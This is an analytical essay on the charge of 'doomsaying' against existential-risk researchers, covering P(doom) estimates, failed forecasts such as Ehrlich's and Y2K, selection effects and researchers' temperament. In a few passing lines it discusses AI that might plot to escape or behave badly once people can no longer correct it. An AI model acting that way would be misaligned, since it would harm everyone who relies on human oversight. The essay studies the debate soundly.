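# The charge of doomsaying against existential-risk researchers

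## Who gets called a doomsayer, and what does the word accuse them of?

A doomsayer is someone who warns of catastrophe, and the word is usually a criticism. Since the early 2000s, a small academic field has studied how humanity might end. Its members are often called doomsayers or, more recently, "doomers", and since 2023 this has happened mostly in arguments about artificial intelligence.

The field takes its central term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction qualifies, and so does a permanent loss of humanity's prospects that leaves people alive. A conventional world war would not qualify, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom also made the risk depend on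 what people know when they face it. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still holds that it was an existential risk then, because nobody could yet rule it out.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. It brought together philosophers, mathematicians, economists and computer scientists. The institute closed on 16 April 2024 after the Faculty of Philosophy declined to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Cambridge set up its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that concentrates on AI. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ their own safety teams. Much of this work grew out of two overlapping movements: effective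 altruism, which is about doing the most good, and the rationalist community, which is about reasoning clearly.

Bostrom initially put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth when he ranked the ways humanity could suddenly go extinct, roughly by probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave AI much more prominence, and the release of GPT-4 in 2023 brought the subject to people who had read none of this work.

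On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". David Krueger, then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence instead of a longer letter so that more people could agree to it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. After that day it was hard to dismiss the worry as one that only outsiders held. But the statement gives no probability, so people could sign it while disagreeing widely about how likely extinction is.

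### From peak oil to AI

Before "doomer" became associated with AI, people used it in the 2000s on internet forums about peak oil, the point when the world's oil output would begin to fall for good. These doomers expected industrial society to collapse soon afterwards. Some prepared for this. Paul Chefurka, a Canadian who called himself a doomer, told readers of his website to modify their homes for the apocalypse and to consider not having children. Others had resigned themselves to it.

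In 2018, users of the message board 4chan drew a cartoon of the "doomer", a man in his twenties with a dark beanie and a cigarette who has given up trying. The word reached a wider public a year later through the dispute over Jonathan Franzen's *New Yorker* essay "What If We Stopped Pretending?", which argued that it was too late to avert climate catastrophe. By then, "climate doomer" meant someone who held that view.

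Critics then applied the word to warnings about AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, petitioned for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* criticised prestigious newspapers and magazines for promoting "populist scaremongering". The business press now uses the label without much explanation. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, *Fortune* ran the headline *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

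The word "doomer" came to AI from climate debates, where it typically described someone who had given up. But most of the people whom critics call AI doomers spend their working lives trying to prevent what they fear.

### P(doom)

People who worry about AI often express how much they worry as P(doom), the probability a person gives to an existential catastrophe caused by AI. The term began among rationalists as shorthand and something of a dark joke. Its earliest known use is in a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler, and it spread widely in 2023.

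A p(doom) estimate is a degree of belief. Nobody can calculate it from past cases because, as AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* points out, humanity has never gone extinct. Including other species would give a base rate, but it is doubtful how well that rate applies to humans.

P(doom) figures also measure different things. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, put about 50% on humanity having somehow irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about 20% on extinction as a result of building it. A journalist could report either figure as his P(doom). Hinton has also given two numbers: above 50% on his own impression, and 10–20% all things considered. Some estimates cover a century and others a decade. Some assume that somebody builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, while others include the chance that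 nobody does. People also often seem to give the probability of catastrophe if nobody tries to prevent it, which can be far higher than the probability after accounting for prevention efforts.

King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, proposes dropping P(doom) from public argument. King says that accelerationists, who want AI developed faster and see these warnings as an obstacle, dismiss the number as made up, and that explaining probability theory to them tends not to help. King also thinks that professing a high P(doom) now marks a person as a member of a certain social group. That seems a fair complaint about how people use the figure, but a less persuasive reason to do without figures, since "I'm worried about AI" could mean anything from 1% to 99%.

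### One label, several views

At least three different views can get a person called an AI doomer:

- Extinction from AI is plausible enough to take seriously, and to make sacrifices to prevent. Anyone who signed the 2023 statement in earnest holds at least this much.
- Extinction is highly probable, and still worth trying to prevent. This is the view of Yudkowsky and others at MIRI.
- Extinction is inevitable and there is no point in trying. This is close to what "doomer" means in arguments about climate, but very few people in AI safety believe it.

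Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 14.4% for extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control, within a hundred years. The philosopher Toby Ord has said 10%. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within this decade above 10%. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares, MIRI's president, thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. Yudkowsky's figure is above 95%.

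Someone can hold the first view without thinking that catastrophe is likely. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that any estimate below 25% would be misguided, but that the subject would deserve very serious attention even at about 1%, because so much is at stake. People buy fire insurance on the same reasoning, and they aren't called doomsayers for it.

Even people close to the field disagree about who the label covers. When one of them asked around at a party, some guests reserved it for people with a P(doom) of roughly 80% or more, some would apply it to a worried person at 5%, and some meant the circle around MIRI. Rob Bensinger, who has worked on MIRI's communications, proposed separate names for different ranges of risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do whatever people can. A person below 2% would be an "AGI risk fractionalist", from 2% to 20% "AGI-wary",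 from 20% to 80% "AGI-alarmed", and above 80% "AGI-grim". The names have not caught on, but they separate views that the ordinary word lumps together, since on this scale Ord is wary and Yudkowsky is grim, with a whole category between them.

### Four claims in one word

People who call someone a doomsayer seem to be making one of four accusations, and it isn't always clear which. Each accusation needs different evidence.

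- **The forecast is wrong.** The psychologist Steven Pinker argues this in Pinker (2026), *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, against the blogger Scott Alexander, who has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan takes Pinker's side of the question in an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. What bears on the claim is evidence about AI, and perhaps the record of earlier forecasts of the same kind.
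- **The forecaster is gloomy.** On this account the warning comes from depression, paranoia or an anxious cast of mind, and AI is only its latest object. To test it one would have to learn something about the people: how they score on measures of mood, say, compared with others of their age and profession.
- **The forecaster is insincere.** Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, tells the companies to stop their "doom trolling", and after the 2023 statement some commentators suspected a publicity exercise, or a bid to shape regulation in the companies' favour. Here the evidence is about who gains from the warning, and whether those who give it act as if they believed it. Soares has put nothing into his retirement account for ten years, which is at least an expensive way to pretend.
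- **The warning does harm.** It might frighten people into despair, or draw attention away from damage that AI is already doing. The climate scientist Michael Mann made a similar complaint about climate doomers, whose message he thought would lead to the same inaction as outright denial. To settle this one would need to study the listeners, and where money and attention go.

None of the four claims implies another. A depressed person can be right about the future, and so can a company with something to sell. A forecast can be correct and still do harm by making people give up, or be mistaken and still do good by leading to precautions that turn out useful for something else. The second and third claims are in tension when a critic makes both about the same person, because if Soares is too despondent to judge the evidence, he presumably means what he says.

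Much of the quarrel consists of someone making one of these claims and someone else answering another. For example, a critic remarks that AI safety people seem miserable, and someone replies that the arguments for danger are sound. The reply may well be true, but it doesn't address the critic's claim about mood.

### Temperament and outlook

The first two claims are the easiest to confuse because English uses the word "pessimist" for both. It can mean someone who thinks catastrophe is likely, usually called an epistemic pessimist, or someone who tends to be despondent or fatalistic whatever the evidence, a dispositional pessimist. Some people are only epistemic pessimists, some only dispositional, some both, and some neither.

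Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who wrote *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, is optimistic on both counts and gives a P(doom) of zero. H. G. Wells was pessimistic on both at the end of his life. Ill and in despair, he wrote in his last book, *Mind at the End of Its Tether* (1945), that the end of everything we call life was close at hand.

Gloom and predictions of catastrophe don't always go together. Arthur Schopenhauer gloomily held that it would be better not to exist, but he forecast no catastrophe and expected life and its misery to continue. Chris Lisle, a US Army Ranger who wrote survival advice for the peak-oil forums, expected society to collapse but urged his fellow doomers to keep a positive attitude, telling them that tough people outlast hard times.

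Bostrom is somewhat like Lisle, though his forecast is much less certain. In *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, a *WIRED* interview from May 2026, Levy calls him a "doomer godfather", while Bostrom calls himself a "fretful optimist". An earlier IAI interview has a similar phrase in its title, *A Frightened Optimist On The Future of Humanity*. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, an interviewer asked for her P(doom), and she first described her temperament, saying she was an optimist. Asked whether that meant zero, she said it was more like 15%.

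Temperament and outlook are probably related to some extent. Believing that everyone may soon die is bad for a person's mood, and a depressed person may judge the evidence too darkly. Even in a single life, it can be hard to tell which caused the other, as with Wells's despair and his belief that the end was coming. It is natural to use one word for both temperament and outlook, but doing so makes it easy to treat a low P(doom) as a desirable trait, like cheerfulness, when the only good reason for a low P(doom) is that catastrophe is unlikely.

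### Whether to use the word at all

Some rationalists have asked people to stop saying "doomer". Their main argument borrows from the investor Paul Graham, who observed that people rarely argue well about anything that has become part of their identity. Someone who thinks extinction is likely, given the evidence they've seen, can change that belief when new evidence appears, but calling themselves a doomer makes the belief part of who they are. It then becomes easier to dismiss people than to answer their arguments, and anyone who changes their mind risks being the odd one out among their friends. One of these objectors admits showing surprise at somebody's P(doom) and regrets the pressure this put on the other person. They add that outsiders chose the name, that many use it as a put-down, and that it sounds like "boomer".

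The best reply is that people who fear extinction from AI spend tens of millions of dollars a year on a political programme, so others are bound to talk about them and will need a short name for them. "AI safety" used to be that name, but Yudkowsky disowned it, saying it had come to cover milder concerns. He promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism" instead, which almost nobody adopted. Critics must now choose between a name the group calls inaccurate and one it calls rude. The critic who made this reply promised to use a better name if the group would agree on one.

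Another answer was that social media would divide people into tribes whatever words they used. Yet another was that staff in some AI safety offices in Berkeley use "doomer" themselves, without meaning it as an insult, for a cluster of views: a high P(doom), the expectation of a sudden leap in AI's abilities, and the expectation that future systems will pursue their goals very rationally. "MIRI-style pessimist" would describe the same views without the derogatory tone.

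Wanting a short name is reasonable, but "doomer" saves few words, because a speaker usually has to add whether they mean someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% or at 95%. The objectors' own substitute, "AI pessimist", also covers people who reject the extinction claim. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender are both deeply pessimistic about AI, and both are scathing about the idea that it will kill everyone. "Pessimist" also brings back the confusion between temperament and outlook, which "thinks extinction likely" would avoid with two more words.

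## Do past failed predictions of doom count against today's warnings?

Many critics who think the forecast is wrong argue mainly from history. They say people have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and it has not come, so the latest prediction probably deserves no more attention than the others did.

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, the Issues & Insights editorial *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) listed his warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade alongside two older ones. Greta Thunberg had said in 2018 that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using fossil fuels within five years. The biologist Paul Ehrlich had said in 1970 that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve to death over the next ten years. Of the three predictions, only Ehrlich's has clearly failed. Thunberg gave a deadline for ending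 fossil fuel use but no date for extinction, and Coxon said only that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which isn't over yet.

One clearer failure dates from 1960, when the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his co-authors argued in *Science* that the world's population would accelerate towards infinity, and put doomsday on 13 November 2026. They expected human ingenuity to keep everyone fed, but thought our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death". A month before the date, DeGeurin (2026) pointed out in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* that the population had reached only about 8.3 billion, and that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about falling birth rates.

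The computer scientist Ben Recht sees AI warnings as a repeat of earlier predictions of doom. In *The Doom Franchise* (2026), he traces these predictions from Ehrlich through *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that used a computer simulation to forecast environmental collapse, to the people who now warn about AI. Each time, Recht argues, someone finds an exponential curve, extends it, and concludes that everybody dies. Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse*, also finds the AI prophecy "no different than the ones of yesteryears", and more interesting as a symptom of old anxieties than as a guide to policy.

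### The Ehrlich–Simon wager

Critics especially like to cite Ehrlich's case because he lost money on it. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Ehrlich argued that population was growing faster than the food supply and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade. He also offered to bet at even odds that England would not exist in the year 2000. The economist Julian Simon, who thought people would find a way around any shortage, proposed a more practical bet on raw materials and let Ehrlich choose the materials.

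Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and in 1980 the two sides notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the basket cost more in September 1990, after inflation, and Ehrlich would pay if it cost less. Over the decade the world's population grew by more than 800 million, and all five metals became cheaper. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. As Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and the Bet* (2026) notes, people have since cited the result as evidence that environmentalists are misguided doomsayers.

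Economists have since asked how much of Ehrlich's loss was due to luck. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, reran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 periods, and the decade from 1980 was among the 15 worst for him. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treated the basket as an investment portfolio and found that, with careful choices, Ehrlich should have won more often than not.

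Simon's defenders Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy instead measure the price in the hours a blue-collar worker must work to buy the basket. In HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight?*, they find that Simon wins 54.2% of the ten-year periods from 1900 to 2019 on that measure. The original contract cancelled the bet if the United States was at war on the closing date, and leaving out the war years raises Simon's share to 69.9%.

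These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The ten-year periods overlap, so 99 of them contain only about ten separate decades' worth of information, and a six-to-four split across ten decades could easily happen by chance. The result also depends heavily on the closing date. If the bet had run from 1980 to 2011, Ehrlich would have won on four of the five metals. According to Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, only copper and chromium cost more in 2024 than in 1980.

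Ten years of metal prices may also be the wrong measure. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, objects that prices show how scarce one resource is relative to others, not whether resources as a whole are running out. Hannah Ritchie, in Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), also calls the bet a poor test, because both men made claims about the long run. But Ritchie's long-run data favour Simon. The world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel a year as in 1900, at prices that have barely changed.

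Pessimists won some bets in the same period. Donella Meadows, a co-author of *The Limits to Growth*, describes a $100 bet on rising temperatures that the climate scientist James Hansen won within six months, when 1990 broke the record on all three measures. Ehrlich later challenged Simon to a second bet, on fifteen trends such as carbon dioxide levels and the number of surviving species. Simon declined, objecting that the trends had too little to do with human welfare. He would have lost on eleven of them.

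So critics would do better to cite the famine forecast in Ehrlich's book than his bet on metal prices. The forecast was specific and dated, and its failure didn't depend on a lucky decade in the metal markets. Food supply per person has grown since the 1980s.

### The year-2000 bug

It is harder to say whether a forecast failed when people acted on it. Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 a program might treat the year as 1900 and crash. Computer scientists warned of failing banks, power stations and aircraft. Estimates of what governments and companies spent on repairs include $100 billion (Pinker), about $300 billion (The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*) and nearly £400 billion (The CFO's *Y2K aftermath*, 2000). Very little went wrong when the date arrived.

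The economist John Quiggin, in *The Y2K scare* (2005), calls most of the money spent on Y2K unproductive or at least misdirected. The best evidence for this comes from places that did little. Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that officials had told travellers to avoid countries such as Italy and Russia, and that embassies there had sent non-essential staff home before the date. Neither country had much trouble. Crooked Timber's *An echo of Y2K* (2009) adds that many organisations began their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, well before they had finished their repairs, and that none of them had serious problems.

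The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem took the opposite view and titled its final report, released in February 2000, *Y2K Aftermath: Crisis Averted*. According to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, the committee's chairman, Bob Bennett, told the Senate that more failures had occurred abroad than the press knew of, because people were embarrassed to admit them. The CFO argued that the countries that did little depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things broke. Some presumably also benefited from corrected software that others had paid for.

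Quiggin's argument seems stronger. If the danger had been anywhere near what people feared, Italy should have had noticeable problems. Programmers did find and fix real faults, but Italy's experience suggests that a much smaller effort would have been enough.

We can say this much only because some countries ignored the warning. When everyone heeds a warning, we can't tell afterwards whether the precautions averted a disaster or none was coming. The same problem applies to extinction, because there is no second planet that skipped the precautions to compare with ours.

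### Pinker and Torres

Pinker made Y2K a central example in "Existential Threats", a chapter of *Enlightenment Now* (2018). The chapter covers predictions of doom from the Hebrew prophets and the Book of Revelation to psychics, televangelists and men with sandwich boards. Pinker uses Y2K to argue that scientists and engineers are also prone to predicting doom. He compares the programmers who took credit for the quiet New Year to a salesman of elephant repellent who cites the absence of elephants as proof that it works.

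Pinker also explains why false alarms would keep coming. People overrate dangers that are easy to picture, give bad news more weight than good, and see those who spread fear as serious and responsible but those who are measured as naive. Pinker calls a stated probability of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence", which these biases tend to inflate. Pinker concedes that some warnings may be true, but argues that people are vulnerable to "techno-apocalyptic delusions" and should discount warnings accordingly.

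Phil Torres, a scholar of existential risk who now publishes as Émile P. Torres, answers Pinker's chapter almost sentence by sentence in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*. Torres objects that religious prophecies and scientific warnings have entirely different grounds, even if both amount to "be wary". On Y2K, Pinker cites a short *New York Times* article that called much of the alarm overblown, but Torres found that it also said there were "legitimate concerns", which Pinker left out. Pinker also cites pages to support his claim that two biases inflate estimates of risk, but those pages mention neither bias. And he omits biases that push the other way, above all the observation selection effect, a distortion that arises because some outcomes leave nobody alive to record them.

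Pinker replied in January 2019 in a letter that the biologist Jerry Coyne published on the blog Why Evolution Is True. The letter answers a shorter article in *Salon*, in which Torres complained that several people quoted in the chapter disagreed with Pinker. Pinker said he had quoted them for their apt phrasing, not to summarize their positions. He called the threat from AI "completely hypothetical" and said that most AI researchers dismissed it. He argued that engineers give every complex product more than one goal ("even my Cuisinart has a safety guard"), so nobody would build a machine with the single goal of making paperclips.

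That is a reasonable defence of the quotations, and the point about engineers is an argument about AI that deserves an answer on its merits. But the letter doesn't address selection effects, which are the most serious problem for an argument from past failures.

### What survivors can learn from having survived

Suppose that humanity has faced three separate dangers, each with a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that somebody gave warning each time. In seven out of eight such histories, nobody is left. In the eighth, people look back on three failed predictions of extinction and conclude that such predictions are always wrong. They would see the same record if the dangers had been imaginary, because anyone alive to check will find that every past forecast of human extinction has failed, whatever the risk was.

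The philosopher John Leslie illustrated an objection to this with a firing squad. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, our survival is some evidence that the past was fairly safe, because we were more likely to survive if it was. Philosophers still disagree about how to count one's own existence as evidence. Either way, past survival gives critics of AI warnings little support, because surviving the 1960s is evidence about the dangers of that decade, which did not include superintelligent AI.

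None of this excuses failed forecasts of smaller disasters. If Ehrlich's famine had come, billions of people would have survived to see that he was right. The same is true of the forecasts about Y2K and running out of metals. Because people could have seen these forecasts come true, their failure is evidence that clever people can be confident and badly wrong about catastrophe. But a fair count would also include the successful warnings, which people who compile lists of failed prophecies tend to leave out. Hansen was right about temperatures, and epidemiologists spent years warning of a pandemic before Covid-19.

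### What a false alarm costs

Even a long run of false alarms would not show that people were wrong to heed them. Suppose a precaution costs $1 and fully averts a loss of $1,000. It is worth taking whenever the probability of the loss is above 1 in 1,000. If a hundred such warnings each have a 1% chance of being true, heeding them all costs $100 and saves $1,000 on average, even though about 99 will prove false.

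The record of failed predictions can still justify a lower probability of doom. If each of *n* comparable warnings had the same independent chance *p* of coming true, the chance that all of them failed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a *p* of 10%, this drops below 5% after 29 failures, so a few dozen comparable failures would be good evidence against a claim of 10%. Equally strong evidence against a claim of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 failures. The record might therefore count against a high P(doom), but it could hardly justify an estimate low enough to make a cheap precaution unreasonable.

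Precautions can do harm, and here the critics have a better argument. In a 2018 op-ed, Pinker warned that false alarms about catastrophe can themselves be catastrophic, citing the nuclear arms race and the Iraq war. Freitas-Groff replies in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* that Pinker considers nuclear weapons a serious problem and would hardly want people to stop discussing them. Alarm about a particular enemy may start an arms race, but a call for gradual disarmament should not.

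The fear of overpopulation is a worse case. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, recounts that Ehrlich wanted to press the Indian government to sterilise men who already had enough children, and wanted the United States to help with a coercive campaign. In 1976 and 1977 India sterilised more than 8 million people, sometimes making ration cards conditional on the operation, and the famine that was supposed to justify such measures never came.

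In the calculation, harm of this kind raises the cost of the precaution. If the cost is 50 units instead of 1, the probability of disaster has to exceed 1 in 20 to justify it. The required probability also rises if the precaution might not work. One that costs 1 unit but averts only a tenth of the loss needs a probability above 1 in 100. For AI, paying a few hundred more researchers to study safety would cost little, while halting development for decades would mean giving up whatever good the technology might have done. Someone with a P(doom) of 1% could consistently support funding the researchers and oppose the halt.

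This reasoning can be abused by claiming a loss so large that any probability of it justifies the precaution. Freitas-Groff says that AI safety advocates once argued somewhat like this but had mostly stopped by 2018, arguing instead that the probability was not small. Their case then depends on the evidence for that probability, as it should.

### Which forecasts are comparable?

A critic who says that forecasts like this one usually fail has to decide which forecasts are similar enough to count. Among all prophecies of the end of the world, including religious ones, the success rate is zero, but it could hardly be otherwise, because a correct prophecy would have left no one to count it. Among scientists' warnings of large but survivable harm, the rate is well above zero. Torres wants to exclude the prophets because of their methods, and Recht wants to include the scientists because their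 charts look alike. Neither choice is obviously wrong, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any single rate.

Quiggin's way of separating Y2K from climate change seems more useful, because it is based on the quality of the evidence. The big decisions about Y2K rested on anecdotes and reports from consultants who stood to profit, and nobody answered even simple objections. Climate science has a vast research literature and an international panel to review it. Warnings about AI fall somewhere between the two. There is a lot of research and many senior scientists are worried, but they disagree widely about how likely the worst outcome is.

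Simon offered an explanation for why the old forecasts failed. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, and people respond by using less of it, looking for more, recycling, and inventing substitutes. Each step towards the disaster gives people a reason to change course, and they have time to do it. Forecasts that extend the current trend without accounting for this response will usually be wrong.

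The main disagreement is probably over whether AI works like this. If dangerous systems first cause small and visible harm, companies and governments can respond as farmers and miners did, and Pinker's confidence in engineers looks reasonable. If nobody can recover from the first serious failure, any response will come too late, and Ehrlich's record is a poor guide. The incentives also differ. Farmers and plant breeders worked hard to prevent the famine Ehrlich predicted, while AI companies are spending enormous sums to bring about the advances that people warning about AI predict.

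### "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

In August 2025 two officials said that the recent forecasts had already failed. One of them, David Sacks, a technology investor and then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) dates the post to two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, which many users found disappointing.

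*David Sacks is correct* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) reprints in full Sacks's argument that doomers had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and soon becomes a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he argued, the leading models were clustering around similar scores, and companies kept overtaking each other. He said models were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives, and people had to prompt them heavily and check their output. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Sacks said predictions of mass job loss were as overhyped as AGI itself. Sacks added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

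Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". One immediate reply, quoted in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*, was that this conclusion depended on a product name. OpenAI had given the name GPT-5 to a cheap, fast model, but could have given it to the stronger one that had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

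The people Sacks and Krishnan had in mind did not think the question was settled. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* draws on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. Most of those asked said their expected date for dangerous AI had moved slightly later over the past year. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell said the case "isn't about imminence", and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out that the usual estimate for AGI had earlier dropped from many decades to somewhere between a few years and twenty. It is hard to see how the forecast "AI 2027" could have failed by the summer of 2025, and its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, called the two officials' posts "deranged and/or dishonest".

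Sixteen months later, Sacks's point about competition has held up fairly well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the front, and none is far ahead of the others. The claims about what AI could not do have held up badly. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved with the help of AI. None of this settles when AGI will arrive, but "effectively proven wrong" was a bad description of the evidence. Sacks was still unpersuaded in September 2026, when he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

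Forecasts of what AI will be able to do come with dates and tests, so anyone can score them, including Pinker's own forecasts about language models. Sceptics have not done well. At the start of 2026, a writer at The Argument reviewed people's predictions about AI for 2025 and was struck by how badly those based on a general dislike of AI, or a general fondness for technology, had done.

Recht argues that the people who predicted AI capabilities correctly drew their scenarios from conversations with engineers and speeches by executives. On this view the scenarios are "design documents, not forecasts", and it is unsurprising that companies with trillions of dollars hit their own targets. The predictions were still correct, and people who feared those targets will take little comfort from hearing that they were deliberate. But Recht's argument does limit how much a good record on capabilities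 should increase trust in predictions of doom. Being right that well-funded engineers will build what they are trying to build is some evidence of understanding the technology. It is much weaker evidence about whether the result will kill everyone, because that depends on how such systems behave once people can no longer correct them.

Nobody can score that second forecast yet, because someone with a P(doom) of 10% over the century and someone who puts it at zero would both expect the world to survive to the end of 2026.

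## Are people who study human extinction gloomy?

People may suspect that anyone who chooses a career studying human extinction was miserable to begin with. Some critics go further and suppose that only a negative or depressed person would want such work.

The accusation often comes as a question. Anders Sandberg, who worked with Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute from 2006 until it closed, said on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that journalists quite often ask him how he sleeps at night. Yudkowsky and Soares answer a blunter question, *Are you just pessimistic?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sometimes the accusation is only a passing description, as when Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes effective altruism as "known for its doom-laden outlook" on AI. That could mean that its members forecast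 doom or that they are gloomy.

Researchers give two different replies. Some say that a person can be preoccupied with worst cases without expecting them to happen, as an actuary or a pathologist can. They may admit to a fretful temperament, but they deny forecasting catastrophe. Others say that a hopeful person can reach a dark conclusion about one subject. They may describe themselves as hopeful about everything except AI, where they do forecast catastrophe.

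### An interest in worst cases

An actuary thinks about house fires and early deaths all day, and still expects nearly all policyholders to be alive when the year ends. Curiosity, caution or a nervous disposition may have led the actuary to the job, but the forecast comes from mortality tables.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* opens with a fable about sparrows who want to raise an owl to help them build nests. Scronkfinkle, a one-eyed sparrow with "a fretful temperament", warns that they should first learn to tame owls. Bostrom leaves the fable unfinished, so readers never learn whether Scronkfinkle was right. When IAI asked Bostrom to choose between optimist and pessimist, he offered "frightened optimist" but objected to the choice because he took both words to describe a bias.

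Bostrom's choice of subjects is also a poor guide to what he expects. *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a world in which superintelligence has gone well, and some readers assumed that he had become more hopeful since *Superintelligence*, which is about the risks. He told the journalist Tom Ough, in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), that there had been "no fundamental shift" in his thinking and that he had written about the risks first because they seemed more urgent. If that is right, both books rest on much the same forecast.

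Ough also describes Bostrom as "generally ultra-serious" and Sandberg as "ebullient and whimsical", but says their outlooks were similar. Their institute doesn't sound especially sombre. Ough found foam pellets in the furniture, left from an afternoon when a researcher's young daughter had hunted the staff with a toy gun, and learned that Sandberg had used the whiteboards to work out what music would be like if time had more than one dimension. These anecdotes come from a friendly visitor, and people who joke at work may still be miserable at home.

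Forecasts are better evidence of whether these researchers expect the worst. In 2022 the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues asked several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports median answers of 4.75% among 15 general experts on existential risk, 3% among AI experts, and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. The existential-risk experts' median was about twelve times the superforecasters', but the median expert still thought AI was about twenty times as likely not to cause extinction by 2100 as to cause it. The experts' figure is rough because there were only 15 of them, and they all answered before GPT-4 came out.

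The comparison with actuaries doesn't defend Yudkowsky against the charge of doomsaying, because his P(doom) is above 95%. He has to defend that estimate on other grounds, as an actuary would if she thought nearly all her clients were about to die.

### Hopeful about everything else

Yudkowsky and Soares say they are "much more optimistic and gung-ho than the average person" about nuclear power, genetic engineering, nanotechnology, new drugs and many other technologies. They expect they worry somewhat less than most people about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios. They believe in the goodness of humanity and mostly don't fear a bleak or dystopian future. They think the future will probably be wonderful if humanity avoids wiping itself out, and that people can still stop AI development in time. They make an exception for AI smarter than people, because other technologies don't think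 for themselves or plot ways to escape.

Worrying about only one thing is evidence against general gloom, which should darken a person's view of most things. Suppose that one in ten gloomy people are less worried than average about both nuclear war and climate change, and that three in ten other people are. Someone who is not gloomy is then three times as likely to be relaxed about both. This ratio, called the likelihood ratio, measures how far the evidence should move belief. A reader who had thought it an even bet that Yudkowsky was gloomy by nature should now put the chance at one in four.

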